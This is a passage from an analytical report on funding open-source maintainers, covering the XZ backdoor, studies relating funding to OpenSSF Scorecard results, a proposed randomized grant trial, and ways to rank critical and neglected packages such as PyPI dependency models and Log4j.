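A steady income might have given Collin more time and made the complaints easier to ignore. But he mentioned his health first, and a salary would not have cured his illness. The attacker, using the name Jia Tan, also offered competent help from someone patient enough to stay, which maintainers say is the hardest thing to get. Jia Tan would have been the obvious candidate if a funder had offered in 2023 to pay for a second maintainer.

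Paying for an audit might not have helped either. Auditors usually review a fixed copy of the public code, which lacked the script that activated the backdoor. Reproducible Builds, which the Core Infrastructure Initiative had supported with $250,000, lets people check that a finished program matches its published source. But the published release archive itself contained the backdoor, so a faithful rebuild would have reproduced it. Comparing the archive with the repository could have exposed the extra script, but release archives often contained generated files missing from the repository, so a difference did not look suspicious.

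The grant most likely to have worked would have paid for someone to work alongside Collin, hired through an organisation that already knew its staff, as Alpha-Omega does through foundations. That person could have reviewed Jia Tan's changes and taken over releases while Collin rested. But a funder would have had to choose a compression library in 2021, and Collin would have had to accept the help. Jia Tan might also have fooled the reviewer, since Jia Tan's early work was mostly good.

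Freund's discovery was lucky, but it also depended on someone having the skill and time to investigate a half-second delay. Microsoft was paying him to work on a database, and no security grant was involved.

### Reasons for turning money down

About one in four of Tidelift's unpaid maintainers did not want pay. Osborne cites earlier research in which developers who did not join GitHub Sponsors, a donation scheme, said they did not need sponsorship or did not contribute for money. For some, payment would turn a hobby into a job with a boss. Heath warns that a funder's control could add to burnout, because people burn out more easily when they lack autonomy.

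Heath's example is RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby language. In 2025 Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the registry, took control of the code from long-standing maintainers, who lost their say in the work. Heath attributes this to pressure to satisfy funders, while Ruby Central said it was protecting the software supply chain.

Funders have responded partly by asking for less in return, as Germany does with its fellowship for maintainers. Having several funders also helps. Scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, receives money from a French public research institute, companies and individual donors. Its corporate sponsors pay €30,000 to €100,000 a year and can take part in committees that discuss priorities. The wider community also has input, but the committees still give paying companies a voice that most users lack. A maintainer who doesn't want money may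 still want an audit or a lawyer's time, which a funder can offer instead.

Payment can also divide volunteers. In 2006 a group called Dunc-Tank raised money so that two release managers of Debian, a version of Linux built largely by volunteers, could each work full time for a month. Some unpaid developers resented the payments and cut back their own work. The release, planned for December, came out the following April, though Debian had missed deadlines before, so the payments may not have caused the delay.

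Individual donations also create visible differences in who gets paid. *GitHub Sponsors* (Shimada, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) found that roughly 60% of the about 9,400 developers seeking sponsors in July 2021 had none. Funders can reduce the risk of resentment by letting the project choose whom to pay and by paying for jobs that volunteers avoid. The PHP Foundation did this when it used Alpha-Omega's grant to hire a security engineer whom maintainers already trusted. This works best where a foundation or committee can make the choice, because a project with two maintainers and money for one salary has no neutral party to decide who gets it.

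A more fundamental objection is that volunteers owe users nothing. Thomas Depierre argued in the essay *I am not a supplier* (2022) that the term "software supply chain" is misleading because a supplier has a contract and gets paid. Open-source licences generally offer the code as is, with no warranty. On this view, a company that wants a vulnerability fixed within a week should pay someone who agrees to meet that deadline.

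In *Who Is Open Source About?*, Lefkowitz (2026) accepts that users have no right to demand free support but rejects the idea that publishing code is simply a gift. Lefkowitz argues that maintainers and users enter a lasting relationship, with social obligations that nobody has properly spelled out. This is a persuasive reason to expect maintainers to warn users before abandoning a project, which takes little effort, but a weaker reason to expect them to spend ten weeks repairing a memory fault. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026), a workshop report, still lists what maintainers are accountable for among its open questions.

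The German agency's contracts avoid the argument by making maintainers suppliers only for work they have agreed to do. A donation creates no duty to do that work. If a funder needs someone to answer vulnerability reports within a set time, it has to write that deadline into a contract, pay enough for the maintainer to meet it, and accept that some maintainers will say no. When one does, the funder can pay a distributor to maintain its own fixes, or support a replacement such as Rustls.

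## Does more money make open-source software safer?

Programmes that pay maintainers assume that better-funded projects produce safer software. Few researchers have tested this, and most of them only compared projects that attracted money with projects that did not. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, made the largest such comparison to focus on security. It looked at general funding, which donors give without a particular security goal.

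### Two thousand popular packages

In *O$$ Security*, Meyers and Brackett (2024) selected the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI and the 1,000 npm packages that the largest number of other packages depended on. They ran two automated tools on each package's GitHub repository.

The first tool, funder-finder, looked for six kinds of support:

- GitHub Sponsors donations to the organisation behind the project
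- GitHub Sponsors donations to any of its three leading contributors
- payments from Tidelift
- money raised through Open Collective, a fundraising platform
- support from NumFOCUS, a non-profit that backs scientific software
- a place in Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source projects

The tool detects whether a project has a source of money but not how much, so a $5 donation counts the same as a salary. It also does not count support from other funders, such as Alpha-Omega and companies that let their staff maintain a project during working hours. The "unfunded" group therefore probably includes some well-supported projects.

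The second tool was OpenSSF's Scorecard, which marks projects out of 10.

| Funding detected | PyPI packages | PyPI average score | npm packages | npm average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.17 | – | 4.30 |
| Any | 295 | 5.58 | – | 4.26 |
| GitHub Sponsors, individual | 243 | 5.52 | 496 | 4.31 |
| GitHub Sponsors, organisation | 67 | 6.01 | 53 | 5.68 |
| Tidelift | 50 | 6.55 | 185 | 4.34 |
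| Open Collective | 36 | 6.36 | 122 | 5.42 |

Every kind of funding in the table was associated with a higher score on PyPI, and the differences were statistically significant. On npm, this was true only of organisational sponsorship and Open Collective. Meyers and Brackett call their method regression analysis, but they published only averages and the differences between them, without regression coefficients. They give no indication that they adjusted for a project's age, size or number of contributors.

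Projects with several funders account for most of the PyPI result. The 214 packages with one funder averaged 5.25, barely more than the unfunded ones, while the 81 with two or more averaged about 6.5. The npm figures by number of funders are less reliable. They imply 1,337 funding links, but the study's count by type gives 877, so one of the entries is probably a misprint.

Funding was associated with better practice in some areas but not others. Funded PyPI packages did better on automated testing, fuzzing and active maintenance, but no better on code review. Funded npm packages were more likely to have a security policy but less likely to use a tool that keeps their dependencies up to date. With 180 such comparisons, about nine would look significant by chance alone. Far more did, so the overall pattern is real, but any single result could be a fluke.

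Meyers and Brackett answered their own question with "kind of", which seems fair for the link between funding and good practice. It is harder to establish whether the money caused the good practice, and whether good practice makes software safer.

### What Scorecard measures

Scorecard runs 18 checks and gives each a result from 0 to 10. It then takes a weighted average:

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

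Here *s*ᵢ is the result of one check and *w*ᵢ is its weight, which is 10 for critical risks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. When a check is inconclusive, the tool records −1 and leaves that check out of the average. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) warns against reading a −1 as a failure.

| Check | Weight | What Scorecard looks for | What it can miss |
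|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 7.5 | Someone other than the author approved recent changes | A reviewer also approved the code that contained Heartbleed |
| Maintained | 7.5 | Recent activity by people with a role in the project | Jia Tan's work on XZ was recent activity |
| Known vulnerabilities | 7.5 | Unfixed flaws in a public database | PHP's memory fault was not public for two years |
| Fuzzing | 5 | Signs that the project uses a fuzzing tool | LLVM used one, but auditors had to repair the setup |
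| Security policy | 5 | A file with the expected name | A good policy in a file with another name |

Some points are much easier to earn than others. If all 18 checks count, their weights add up to 105, so a project that adds a security policy can gain up to 10 × 5 / 105, or 0.48 points. That is more than the gap of 0.41 between funded and unfunded PyPI packages. But a project could spend months fixing flaws found in an audit without changing its score.

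A score for good practice therefore shows which precautions a project takes, not how many attacks they have prevented. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) matches each check to a type of attack it could help prevent. This is a good reason to expect some benefit, but someone still has to measure it.

### Do projects with high scores have fewer vulnerabilities?

In the first large test, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) studied 2,422 npm and PyPI packages and found that packages with higher Scorecard scores had more vulnerabilities, about half a vulnerability more for each extra point. The individual practices explained at most 12% of the differences in vulnerability counts between packages.

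Popularity may explain this, since people examine popular packages more closely and find more flaws, as they did in OpenSSL after 2014. The packages in the sample averaged 72 million downloads. Zahan and colleagues also chose only packages with at least one reported vulnerability.

A larger study found evidence to the contrary. In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) counted the unfixed vulnerabilities in the code and dependencies of 146,951 npm repositories. Repositories with higher scores had fewer, even when matched with low-scoring ones of similar size, age and popularity.

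However, some of this link is probably automatic, because one of Scorecard's checks counts the same vulnerabilities and the overall score appears to include that check. A repository with ten open vulnerabilities gets 0 on the check, which lowers its total. The study also used data from a single point in time, so it cannot show whether good practice came before the low count.

Response times were less encouraging. Zahan and Williams measured how long packages kept using a vulnerable dependency after a fixed version came out. The average was 1,085 days among the roughly 22,000 packages with usable data. In the matched comparison, high-scoring packages took about 75 days longer to update than low-scoring ones. High scores were associated with faster updates in large projects with many contributors, but with slower updates in small, older ones. The researchers suggest that security practices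 add work that small teams struggle to handle. If so, a funder who pays a lone maintainer to complete a long security checklist could delay the next fix.

Scorecard is most useful for spotting projects in poor condition. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites earlier work in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0 for active maintenance. A funder should take a score of 0 seriously, but a rise from 5.2 to 5.6 is weak evidence that users are safer.

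### Paying maintainers to raise their scores

The company Tidelift pays maintainers to do specific security tasks. From June 2022 to May 2023, it paid one group to improve their Scorecard results. Tidelift's *New data showing the impact of paying maintainers to improve open source* (Hanford, 2023) reports that the group's average score rose 57% to 7.2, while other packages averaged 3.3.

The 57% rise implies that the paid group started at about 4.6, apparently in September 2021. If other packages were already at about 3.3, the paid group started 1.3 points ahead. It then gained about 2.6 points, two-thirds of the final gap of 3.9. That is still a large improvement, and it is very unlikely that so many maintainers would have made it unprompted.

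But Tidelift was measuring its own product, and it paid people to raise the number it reported. The paid group was also small, at 26, and Meyers and Brackett found the description of the comparison group vague. They add that 55% of the paid group were neutral about continuing the work without pay or unlikely to do so. A policy file stays in place after the money stops, but somebody has to keep reviewing code and updating dependencies.

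In the Atlantic Council's npm data, the results closely follow what Tidelift asks for. Tidelift's contracts require a security policy, and the packages it funded scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded ones on the check for one. They scored 3.7 points lower on the check for tools that update dependencies. Their overall average was almost the same as that of unfunded packages.

Paying for specific tasks evidently gets them done. This works well when the funder chooses tasks that matter, such as requiring two-factor authentication for everyone who can publish a release.

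### What small donations change

Donors have given more than $100 million to maintainers and projects through GitHub Sponsors since 2019, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. Several studies have examined how these donations affect a developer's activity, but not security.

*Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) followed 8,028 developers who had signed up for sponsorship. Their activity rose slightly after donations, but the increase did not last. Most of the developers thought sponsorship could motivate them but were unhappy with how little they received. They believed that useful work attracted sponsors, but a developer's social standing on GitHub predicted sponsorship better. In the survey by Shimada and colleagues, sponsored developers most often answered that having sponsors had not affected them.

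In *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied about 100,000 GitHub users. Developers who joined the sponsorship scheme became more productive after its launch, even though joining alone brought no money. Those who then received sponsorship, whatever the amount, started fewer new projects and did less community work, but wrote about as much code as before. The researchers suggest that payment weakened some developers' own reasons for helping others.

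Starting fewer new projects may not harm security, since a maintainer with fewer projects has more time for each. A decline in community work is more worrying if that work includes answering reports or training newcomers. Other research cited by Osborne found that small donations shortened response times and increased maintenance work, though another study found their overall effect trivial. The effect also seems to depend on a project's size, maturity and community, according to *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026).

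These results say little about larger grants. A year's salary could have quite a different effect from $20 a month.

### How useless money can look useful

All simple comparisons of funded and unfunded projects suffer from selection bias. Well-run projects would probably have scored well without funding, and they also attract it more easily because they have people who can write applications, thank donors and set up a bank account.

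In the invented example below, funding has no effect on the score of any of the 1,000 projects. The well-run projects all score 6.5 and the others all score 4.5. Funders support 40% of the well-run projects but 23% of the others.

| | Funded | Not funded |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run projects (score 6.5) | 160 | 240 |
| Other projects (score 4.5) | 140 | 460 |
| Average score | 5.57 | 5.19 |

The funded projects score 0.38 points higher, almost exactly the gap that Meyers and Brackett found on PyPI. A modest preference among funders for well-run projects would be enough to produce their result, though this does not prove that the money in their study was useless. They acknowledge that it is at least as plausible that good practice attracts money as that money produces good practice.

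In general:

observed gap = effect of the money + gap that would have existed anyway

A grant's additionality is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. The bias can also make grants look less effective than they are. The Core Infrastructure Initiative gave most to OpenSSL because OpenSSL was in trouble. If many funders choose projects that way, funded projects will look worse than average even when the grants help.

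Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source*, advise funders to start with each grant's goals and to look for effects within a year, after one to three years, and later. They also warn that projects may start working towards whatever the funder measures. At the time, they knew of no randomised trial of open-source funding.

Many funders do not keep the necessary records. The European Commission's Next Generation Internet programme provided €140 million to more than 1,200 projects between 2019 and 2024. It had no central register of how much each project received, when, or for what, and one coordinator described the data as very hard to obtain.

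### Germany's grants against similar projects

A newer study, *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026), tries to estimate what would have happened without early grants from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund. Domenech Burin did the evaluation while working as a data scientist at the agency that runs the fund. The study covers 12 repositories belonging to PyPI, RubyGems, curl and the programming language Fortran.

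The method has three steps:

1. Find unfunded repositories that resemble the funded ones in popularity and in how many other projects depend on them. There were 62.
2. Identify patterns in the unfunded repositories' activity over time, and work out how closely each funded repository had followed those patterns before its grant.
3. Use the same patterns to project what each funded repository would have done without the grant, and compare that with what it did.

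The table converts the study's logarithmic estimates into percentages. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the grants had no effect.

| Measure | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed changes | +138% | 0.04 |
| Accepted proposals | +176% | 0.04 |
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.0001 |
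| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

Domenech Burin concludes that the grants increased activity by existing developers but did not attract new ones or help clear the backlog. The evidence that activity increased is fairly good, though the sizes of the increases are very uncertain. The conclusion about the backlog is less secure, because the estimated effect on closed issues is nearly as large as the one on proposed changes but too noisy to distinguish from zero. The apparent halving of releases deserves a closer look, because users benefit from a fix only once it reaches them in a release.

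The study covers 12 repositories, five of them PyPI's, but in effect evaluates only four grants. The grants also funded different work, as curl's developers worked through 122 known bugs while much of the PyPI money went to new features. The study doesn't measure security, and a tripling of new issues could mean more interested users, more bugs or more AI-generated noise.

The best comparison group would have been projects that the agency shortlisted but could not afford to fund. Domenech Burin could not include them because they had not agreed to let researchers use their data. Any funder can avoid this problem by asking applicants for permission on the application form.

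### A fairer test

A funder with more good applicants than money can choose among them by lottery. Because chance decides who gets a grant, the winners and losers should be similar in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure. Randomized experiments are possible in software security. After Heartbleed, Durumeric and colleagues chose at random which network operators to warn first.

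The following design is the author's illustration, and its numbers are rough.

1. The funder invites applications and removes projects that are unsuitable or too unimportant to justify a grant. It funds the few that obviously cannot wait and leaves them out of the trial.
2. It sorts the remaining projects into groups of similar size. Projects that share a maintainer enter the draw together, since money for one would help the others.
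3. It draws lots within each group. Half the projects receive a grant in the first year and the other half a year later, so every project eventually gets paid.
4. Independent assessors measure both halves before the first grants and again at the end of the first year.
5. The analysis counts every project in the half it was drawn into, even if its maintainer drops out. Otherwise the projects that coped best would dominate the results.

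Before the draw, the funder should publish the outcomes it will measure, so that it can't pick the most flattering ones later. Three outcomes would cover much of what a grant should improve.

**Time to fix** is the time from a valid report to a release containing the repair. The average has to include reports still open at the end, or a project could improve it by ignoring its hardest problems. Many small projects will receive no serious report in a year, so the assessors could also look at how quickly those projects replace vulnerable dependencies.

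The share of security reports closed within, say, 30 days shows whether a project is keeping up. An assessor should check a sample of the closed reports to see whether valid ones were rejected, since rejecting a report is the quickest way to close it. Rejecting an invalid report promptly is useful and should count as a success.

**The number of people able to release a fix** shows whether the project could cope if its maintainer fell ill. The assessors could ask each project to publish a small release without its usual release manager. They should also ask how well the other maintainers know the person who stands in, because XZ improved on this measure when Jia Tan, who later planted a backdoor, joined.

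The number of projects needed depends on how much they differ from each other and how small an improvement the funder wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the usual approximation is:

*n* = 15.7 × (*σ* / *δ*)²

Here *n* is the number of projects in each half, *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome across projects and *δ* is the improvement. A similar formula covers yes-or-no outcomes.

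| Outcome | Improvement to detect | Projects in each half |
|---|---|---|
| A second person can publish a release | From 39% of projects to 64% | 59 |
| Share of reports closed within 30 days | 15 percentage points, if the standard deviation is 30 | 63 |
| Time to replace a vulnerable dependency | One quarter | 172 |

The 39% comes from Tidelift's survey, in which 61% of unpaid maintainers worked alone. The last row uses the average and standard deviation that Zahan and Williams found on npm, where times varied enormously. If projects' past and future speeds have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for past speed reduces the number of projects needed in each half from 172 to about 88. A trial with 100 projects in each half would then be large enough for all three outcomes, with some room for dropouts.

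At $50,000 per project, such a trial would cost $5 million a year for two years, plus the assessors' fees. That is slightly less per year than Alpha-Omega gave in grants in 2025. The money would go to maintainers in any case, so the experiment would add only the measurement and a year's delay for half the projects.

Even this trial would be far too small to show whether grants prevent attacks. If 1% of projects suffer a serious attack each year and a grant halves that risk, detecting the effect would require more than 9,000 projects. Funders will have to rely on measures like the three above and accept that linking them to actual attacks is partly a matter of judgement.

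A funder with $1 million could support 20 projects at this rate. If it funded just ten of them in the first year, it could reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a rise of 38 percentage points in the share of reports closed. It would do better to join other funders in a shared trial that uses the same measures.

Foundations with their own security staff have a cheaper option. The Eclipse Foundation's team cannot work closely with all of the foundation's more than 400 projects at once, so some have to wait. If the team helped projects of similar urgency in random order, it could compare those it had reached with those still waiting, without any extra grant money.

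## How can a funder tell which projects are critical and neglected?

A lottery can choose fairly among applicants, but the projects that most need help may never apply, so a funder also has to look for them. A project is critical if its failure would harm a lot of other software, and neglected if too few people maintain it. Researchers have found several ways to estimate how critical a project is, but neglect is harder to see from outside.

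### Counting what companies use

The Core Infrastructure Initiative used its first Census, in 2015, to look for the Debian packages most critical to a Linux server. Later censuses covered the libraries that companies build into their own applications. The Linux Foundation (2022) and Harvard published Census II in March 2022. *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study* (Bly, 2024) announced Census III in December 2024.

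Companies rarely publish a list of the open-source code in their products. Frank Nagle of Harvard and colleagues therefore went to firms that scan customers' code for licence problems, and obtained nearly 600,000 observations. Nagle describes the method in Brookings' *How to prioritize the improvement of open-source software security*. Some scanning firms had many more customers than others, so the team converted each firm's counts to z-scores, which measure how far a count lies above or below the average:

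*z* = (count − average) / standard deviation

The team then made eight lists of 500 packages. It separated packages that developers had chosen directly from those that came in through other packages. It also separated JavaScript packages from the rest, because JavaScript programmers use so many tiny packages that these would have filled a combined list. Finally, it ranked packages with and without regard to version.

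Unlike any public database, the Census covers private products, but only those of the scanning firms' customers, and only one layer of their software. It is also slow, since the scans behind Census II dated from 2020. Its rankings measure use, not neglect, but the team also examined the 50 most used packages outside JavaScript and found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in 2021.

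### Scoring activity

Google and OpenSSF introduced the Criticality Score in 2020. It rates a project from 0 to 1 using public data, so anyone can run it on any project in minutes. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* gives the formula:

*C* = (1 / Σ *α*ᵢ) × Σ *α*ᵢ · log(1 + *S*ᵢ) / log(1 + max(*S*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ))

Here *S*ᵢ is one measurement of the project, *α*ᵢ is its weight, and *T*ᵢ is the level at which the project gets full marks for it. The logarithm keeps very large projects from dominating the ranking. For example, the tool estimates how many others use a project by counting mentions of it in commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to their changes. According to PyPI's page for the tool, a project needs 500,000 mentions for full marks. In the worked example in GitHub's *criticality score*, the large project has 454,393 mentions and scores 0.99 on this measure. A project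 with 500 mentions would still score 0.47.

Most of the other inputs to the Criticality Score measure how active a project is. Phoronix's *Open Source Security Foundation's Criticality Score 2.0 Debuts* lists the number of contributors, the frequency of changes, recent releases, and issues closed or updated in the past 90 days. The score is therefore a poor guide to neglect. If two libraries have the same number of users, one with a single maintainer scores lower than one with a hundred active contributors, though it probably needs the money more.

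The two approaches often disagree. Plate (2022), in *Apples and apples?*, calculated the Criticality Score for 1,342 packages from Census II. The packages averaged only 0.45, one scored 0.02, and few were among the 200 top-scoring projects in their programming language. One reason is that the score cannot count private products that use a package. Alpha-Omega used both lists as a starting point, which seems sensible given how little they overlap.

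### Comparing importance with quality

Champion and Hill (2021), in *Underproduction*, tried to measure neglect directly. They call software underproduced when its quality lags behind its importance, and they looked for such software among 21,902 Debian packages. They measured importance by counting how many of about 200,000 computers had each package installed. They measured quality by how quickly Debian's volunteers resolved bug reports, allowing for each bug's severity and including bugs that were still open.

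They ranked the packages on both measures, from 1 for the least installed or slowest to 21,902 for the most installed or fastest, and compared the ranks:

*U* = ln(importance rank / quality rank)

A package has a *U* of zero if its importance and quality ranks match, and a positive *U* if it is underproduced. Ranks count up from the lowest, so a package that ranks 20,000th for importance and 2,000th for quality has a *U* of ln 10, or about 2.3. A package that ranks 200th and 20th has the same *U*, even though hardly anybody has installed it. A funder using this measure should therefore set a minimum level of importance first.

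Champion and Hill found at least 4,327 underproduced packages, about one in five. They counted only those whose *U* was clearly above zero, which was hard to establish for many packages because two-thirds had ten or fewer bug reports. As a check, they looked at how often someone other than a package's maintainer had to update it. Their model predicted about 0.5 such updates for a badly underproduced package and 0.05 for one whose ranks matched.

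Desktop software dominated the top of the list. The most underproduced package was a power manager for the GNOME desktop, whose faults may be more of a nuisance than a danger. The method also ranks packages only against each other, so it would label just as many "neglected" whether all of them were well maintained or all were poorly maintained.

The study counted a bug as resolved once Debian's volunteers had forwarded it to the software's own developers, which is a more serious problem for funders. A package could therefore look healthy if its Debian volunteer was diligent, even when its own maintainer was exhausted.

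*Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (Champion and Hill, 2024), a later study of Debian, found that packages with more contributors had a higher risk of underproduction, and that packages maintained by a team did no better than others. Difficult packages may need more people, but having many contributors evidently doesn't prove that a project is getting the maintenance it needs.

### How neglect spreads through PyPI

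In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, three researchers in Munich combined importance and maintenance in a single model of PyPI. They used data from February 2026 on 718,750 packages and just over two million dependencies between them.

Each package starts with a maintenance score from 0 to 10, taken from Scorecard's "Maintained" check, which covers the past 90 days. The model adds this score to the scores of all the package's direct and indirect dependencies, on the assumption that a package is only as well maintained as the software it depends on. The sum of these totals represents the state of the whole registry.

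A package's score therefore counts once for itself and once for every package that needs it. If that score changes by Δ*m*ₚ, the state of the registry changes by

*E*(*p*) = Δ*m*ₚ × Σ *o*ₚ,q

where the sum runs over every package *q* in the registry, and *o*ₚ,q is 1 if *q* is *p* itself or needs *p* directly or indirectly, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the package's reach. Dividing *E*(*p*) by the total for all packages gives the package's share of the impact.

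The researchers calculated these shares for two extreme cases, one where each package's score rises to 10 and one where it falls to 0. An invented registry of five packages shows how different the results can be. *Client* uses *parser*, *web* uses *client*, *shop* uses *web*, and *chart* uses *parser*.

| Package | Score | Reach | Gain if the score rises to 10 | Loss if it falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
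| parser | 8 | 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| client | 1 | 3 | 9 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| web | 9 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| shop | 4 | 1 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| chart | 0 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Total | | | 55 | 65 |

*Client* accounts for 27 of the 55 points of possible gain (49%) because it is in poor shape and two other packages rely on it. *Parser* has the widest reach but little room to improve. It accounts for 62% of the possible loss, so a funder would want to keep it healthy.

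To choose packages for support, the researchers ranked them by possible gain and by possible loss, took the highest-ranked packages from each list until they had covered 80% of the impact, then merged the two selections. In the example, this selects *client*, *parser* and *chart* for the gains, and *parser* and *web* for the losses, leaving out only *shop*. In PyPI, it selected only 730 packages, about 0.1% of the registry, which together accounted for 80.01% of the possible gain and 82.15% of the possible loss. None of 10,000 random selections of the same size came close.

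This is encouraging for funders because 730 is a manageable number. But the percentages describe the model and do not predict what grants would achieve. A small library that works and needs no changes can score 0 for maintenance, and paying someone to change it would raise the score without helping anyone. The model also weights every dependent equally, whether it is a student's abandoned exercise or a program that a bank relies on, and it ignores all software outside PyPI.

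### What existing funders chose

The researchers ran the same calculation on packages that already receive support. Their GitHub Sponsors group includes any package whose repository owner had ever received a donation. Ecosyste.ms runs funds that pay widely used projects. PageRank, devised to rank web pages, scores packages highly when many others depend on them, especially if those others are important themselves.

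| Selection | Packages | Share of possible gain | Share of possible loss | Single maintainer | Has a donation link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's choice | 730 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 42.6% | 33.6% |
| Top packages by PageRank | 730 | 69.7% | 84.6% | – | – |
| Tidelift, full support only | 277 | 22.7% | 38.7% | 36.5% | 76.9% |
| Ecosyste.ms | 97 | 25.9% | 38.0% | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 27.9% | 36.7% | 26.2% | nearly 100% |

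The researchers chose the model's selection with the same formula they used to judge it, so it was bound to do well. The comparison also favours larger groups, so Ecosyste.ms did well to reach about a third of the model's possible gain with fewer than a seventh as many packages. There are 28 times as many sponsored packages as packages in the model's list, but their possible gain is only about a third as large. Donors tend to support developers they know or like, which is a good reason to give but a poor way to find obscure libraries.

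All three existing schemes cover a larger share of the possible loss than of the possible gain. Under the formula, this means that their packages, weighted by reach, were better maintained than the registry as a whole. As in the Atlantic Council's study, it is unclear whether the funding caused this. Either way, a new funder looking for neglected packages would do better to start with those the schemes don't cover.

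Download counts are an unreliable shortcut. Their rank correlation with PageRank was only 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Automated systems download the same packages repeatedly, while caches serve copies that go uncounted. PyPI stopped providing official download statistics partly for these reasons. PageRank is a better substitute, sharing 425 of its top 730 packages with the model, but it does not distinguish healthy packages from neglected ones.

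### Would the lists have caught Log4j?

Log4Shell was a flaw in a feature that Log4j's volunteers accepted from a contributor in 2013. The feature let Log4j look up information at an address in the text it was recording. An attacker could type such an address into a chat message or a user name, and Log4j would fetch and run code from that address. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and a fix followed the next day.

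By then, OpenSSF had a working group that listed critical projects, but Log4j was not on the list. On 11 December, two days too late, Wheeler (2021) suggested in *Proposal* that the group add it. The group was close, though. An early version of Census II had put two other Java logging libraries, slf4j and logback, at the top, and OSTIF was already reviewing slf4j with Google's support.

The final Census II ranked Log4j 38th among non-JavaScript packages for direct use and 126th for indirect use. The census came out three months after the flaw became public, but used data from 2020. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of US officials and company security experts, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that Log4j ranked only 252nd by downloads in late 2021.

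Whether those ranks were high enough depends on the budget. OpenSSF planned 50 reviews in the first year and 200 in the second. At that pace, a funder working down the ranking by direct use would have reached Log4j in the first year, and one using the ranking by indirect use would have reached it in the second. A funder using the ranking by downloads would have stopped two places short of it at the end of the second year.

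A funder looking for signs of neglect might not have prioritized Log4j, because it belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, which had clear procedures for testing and approving code. The volunteers lacked someone who understood the security risks of the vulnerable feature. The Board concluded that a focused review by such a person could have found the flaw, while Apache's developers thought automated testing would have missed it. A reviewer could have drawn on talks at security conferences in 2015 and 2016 that warned about the underlying technology.

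Even if the flaw had been found earlier, users would still have had to update. Nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j, and one US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about a year's work for 16 people. Four years later, 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to figures from the security firm Sonatype reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025).

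The Board proposed that the teams that handle security flaws at major software vendors pool their data and list the critical packages for each industry. This would be slower than running a public tool, but it could reveal the contents of products the tool can't inspect.

### Would they have caught XZ?

XZ Utils was a harder case. Census II could not have helped much, because it examined applications and XZ is part of the operating system. Wheeler (2024), in *Now available*, warned that Census III, which used the same kind of data, would necessarily undercount such system packages. The first Census had examined system software, but none of the Initiative's known grants went to XZ.

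Public data could have shown that XZ was important. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) gave XZ the maximum score on two measures of how much other software depends on it, and 0.64 out of 1 on a measure of how easily a newcomer could gain control. But these scores came after the attack, when everyone already knew XZ had been a target. They would be more convincing if the same method, applied to data from 2021, had produced a short list that included XZ.

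Measures of neglect would have become less useful once Jia Tan joined XZ. In a model like the one for PyPI, the new activity would have reduced the project's possible gain, and a funder might have concluded that help had arrived.

### What to check by hand

A ranking can reduce millions of projects to several hundred, which someone then has to check. At two hours each, checking the 730 PyPI packages would take one person about nine months. That would cost about $220,000 at OpenSSF's planning rate, roughly what its plan allowed for a single code review.

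The checker should start by finding out who does the work. The PyPI researchers counted 12,255 different people behind their 730 packages, or about 17 per package, because they included every listed member of an organisation that owned a repository. Far fewer will have approved a change or published a release in the past year. The researchers may also have undercounted the maintainers of repositories in one person's name, because they assumed each had only one.

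Public records of funding are just as incomplete. Only a third of the 730 packages had a donation link, but a project without one may have a maintainer whose employer pays for the work. So a funder has to ask who pays now, how long the money will last, and what would happen without a new grant.

The funder also has to ask whether the maintainer wants help. This is easy, because 97% of the 730 packages list a contact address, and the answer can change the ranking. If the maintainer of *client* in the example would accept only enough help to raise the package's score from 1 to 4, the gain would fall from 27 to 9, and *parser* and *chart* would both become better choices.

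Some projects will have no maintainer to ask. If the earlier finding that 75.9% of PyPI packages score 0 for maintenance held for all 718,750 packages in the 2026 model, about 545,000 would look abandoned. That figure greatly overstates the number of abandoned projects that matter, because it includes finished software and packages that nobody uses. A funder should look for packages with no recent release, unanswered security reports and many current users.

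Log4j's developers had not updated version 1 since 2015, and nobody was fixing its several known vulnerabilities. Yet it was nearly three times as widely used as version 2 in the Census II data. The Log4Shell flaw did not affect version 1, so most of the Log4j users in that data were not exposed to it.

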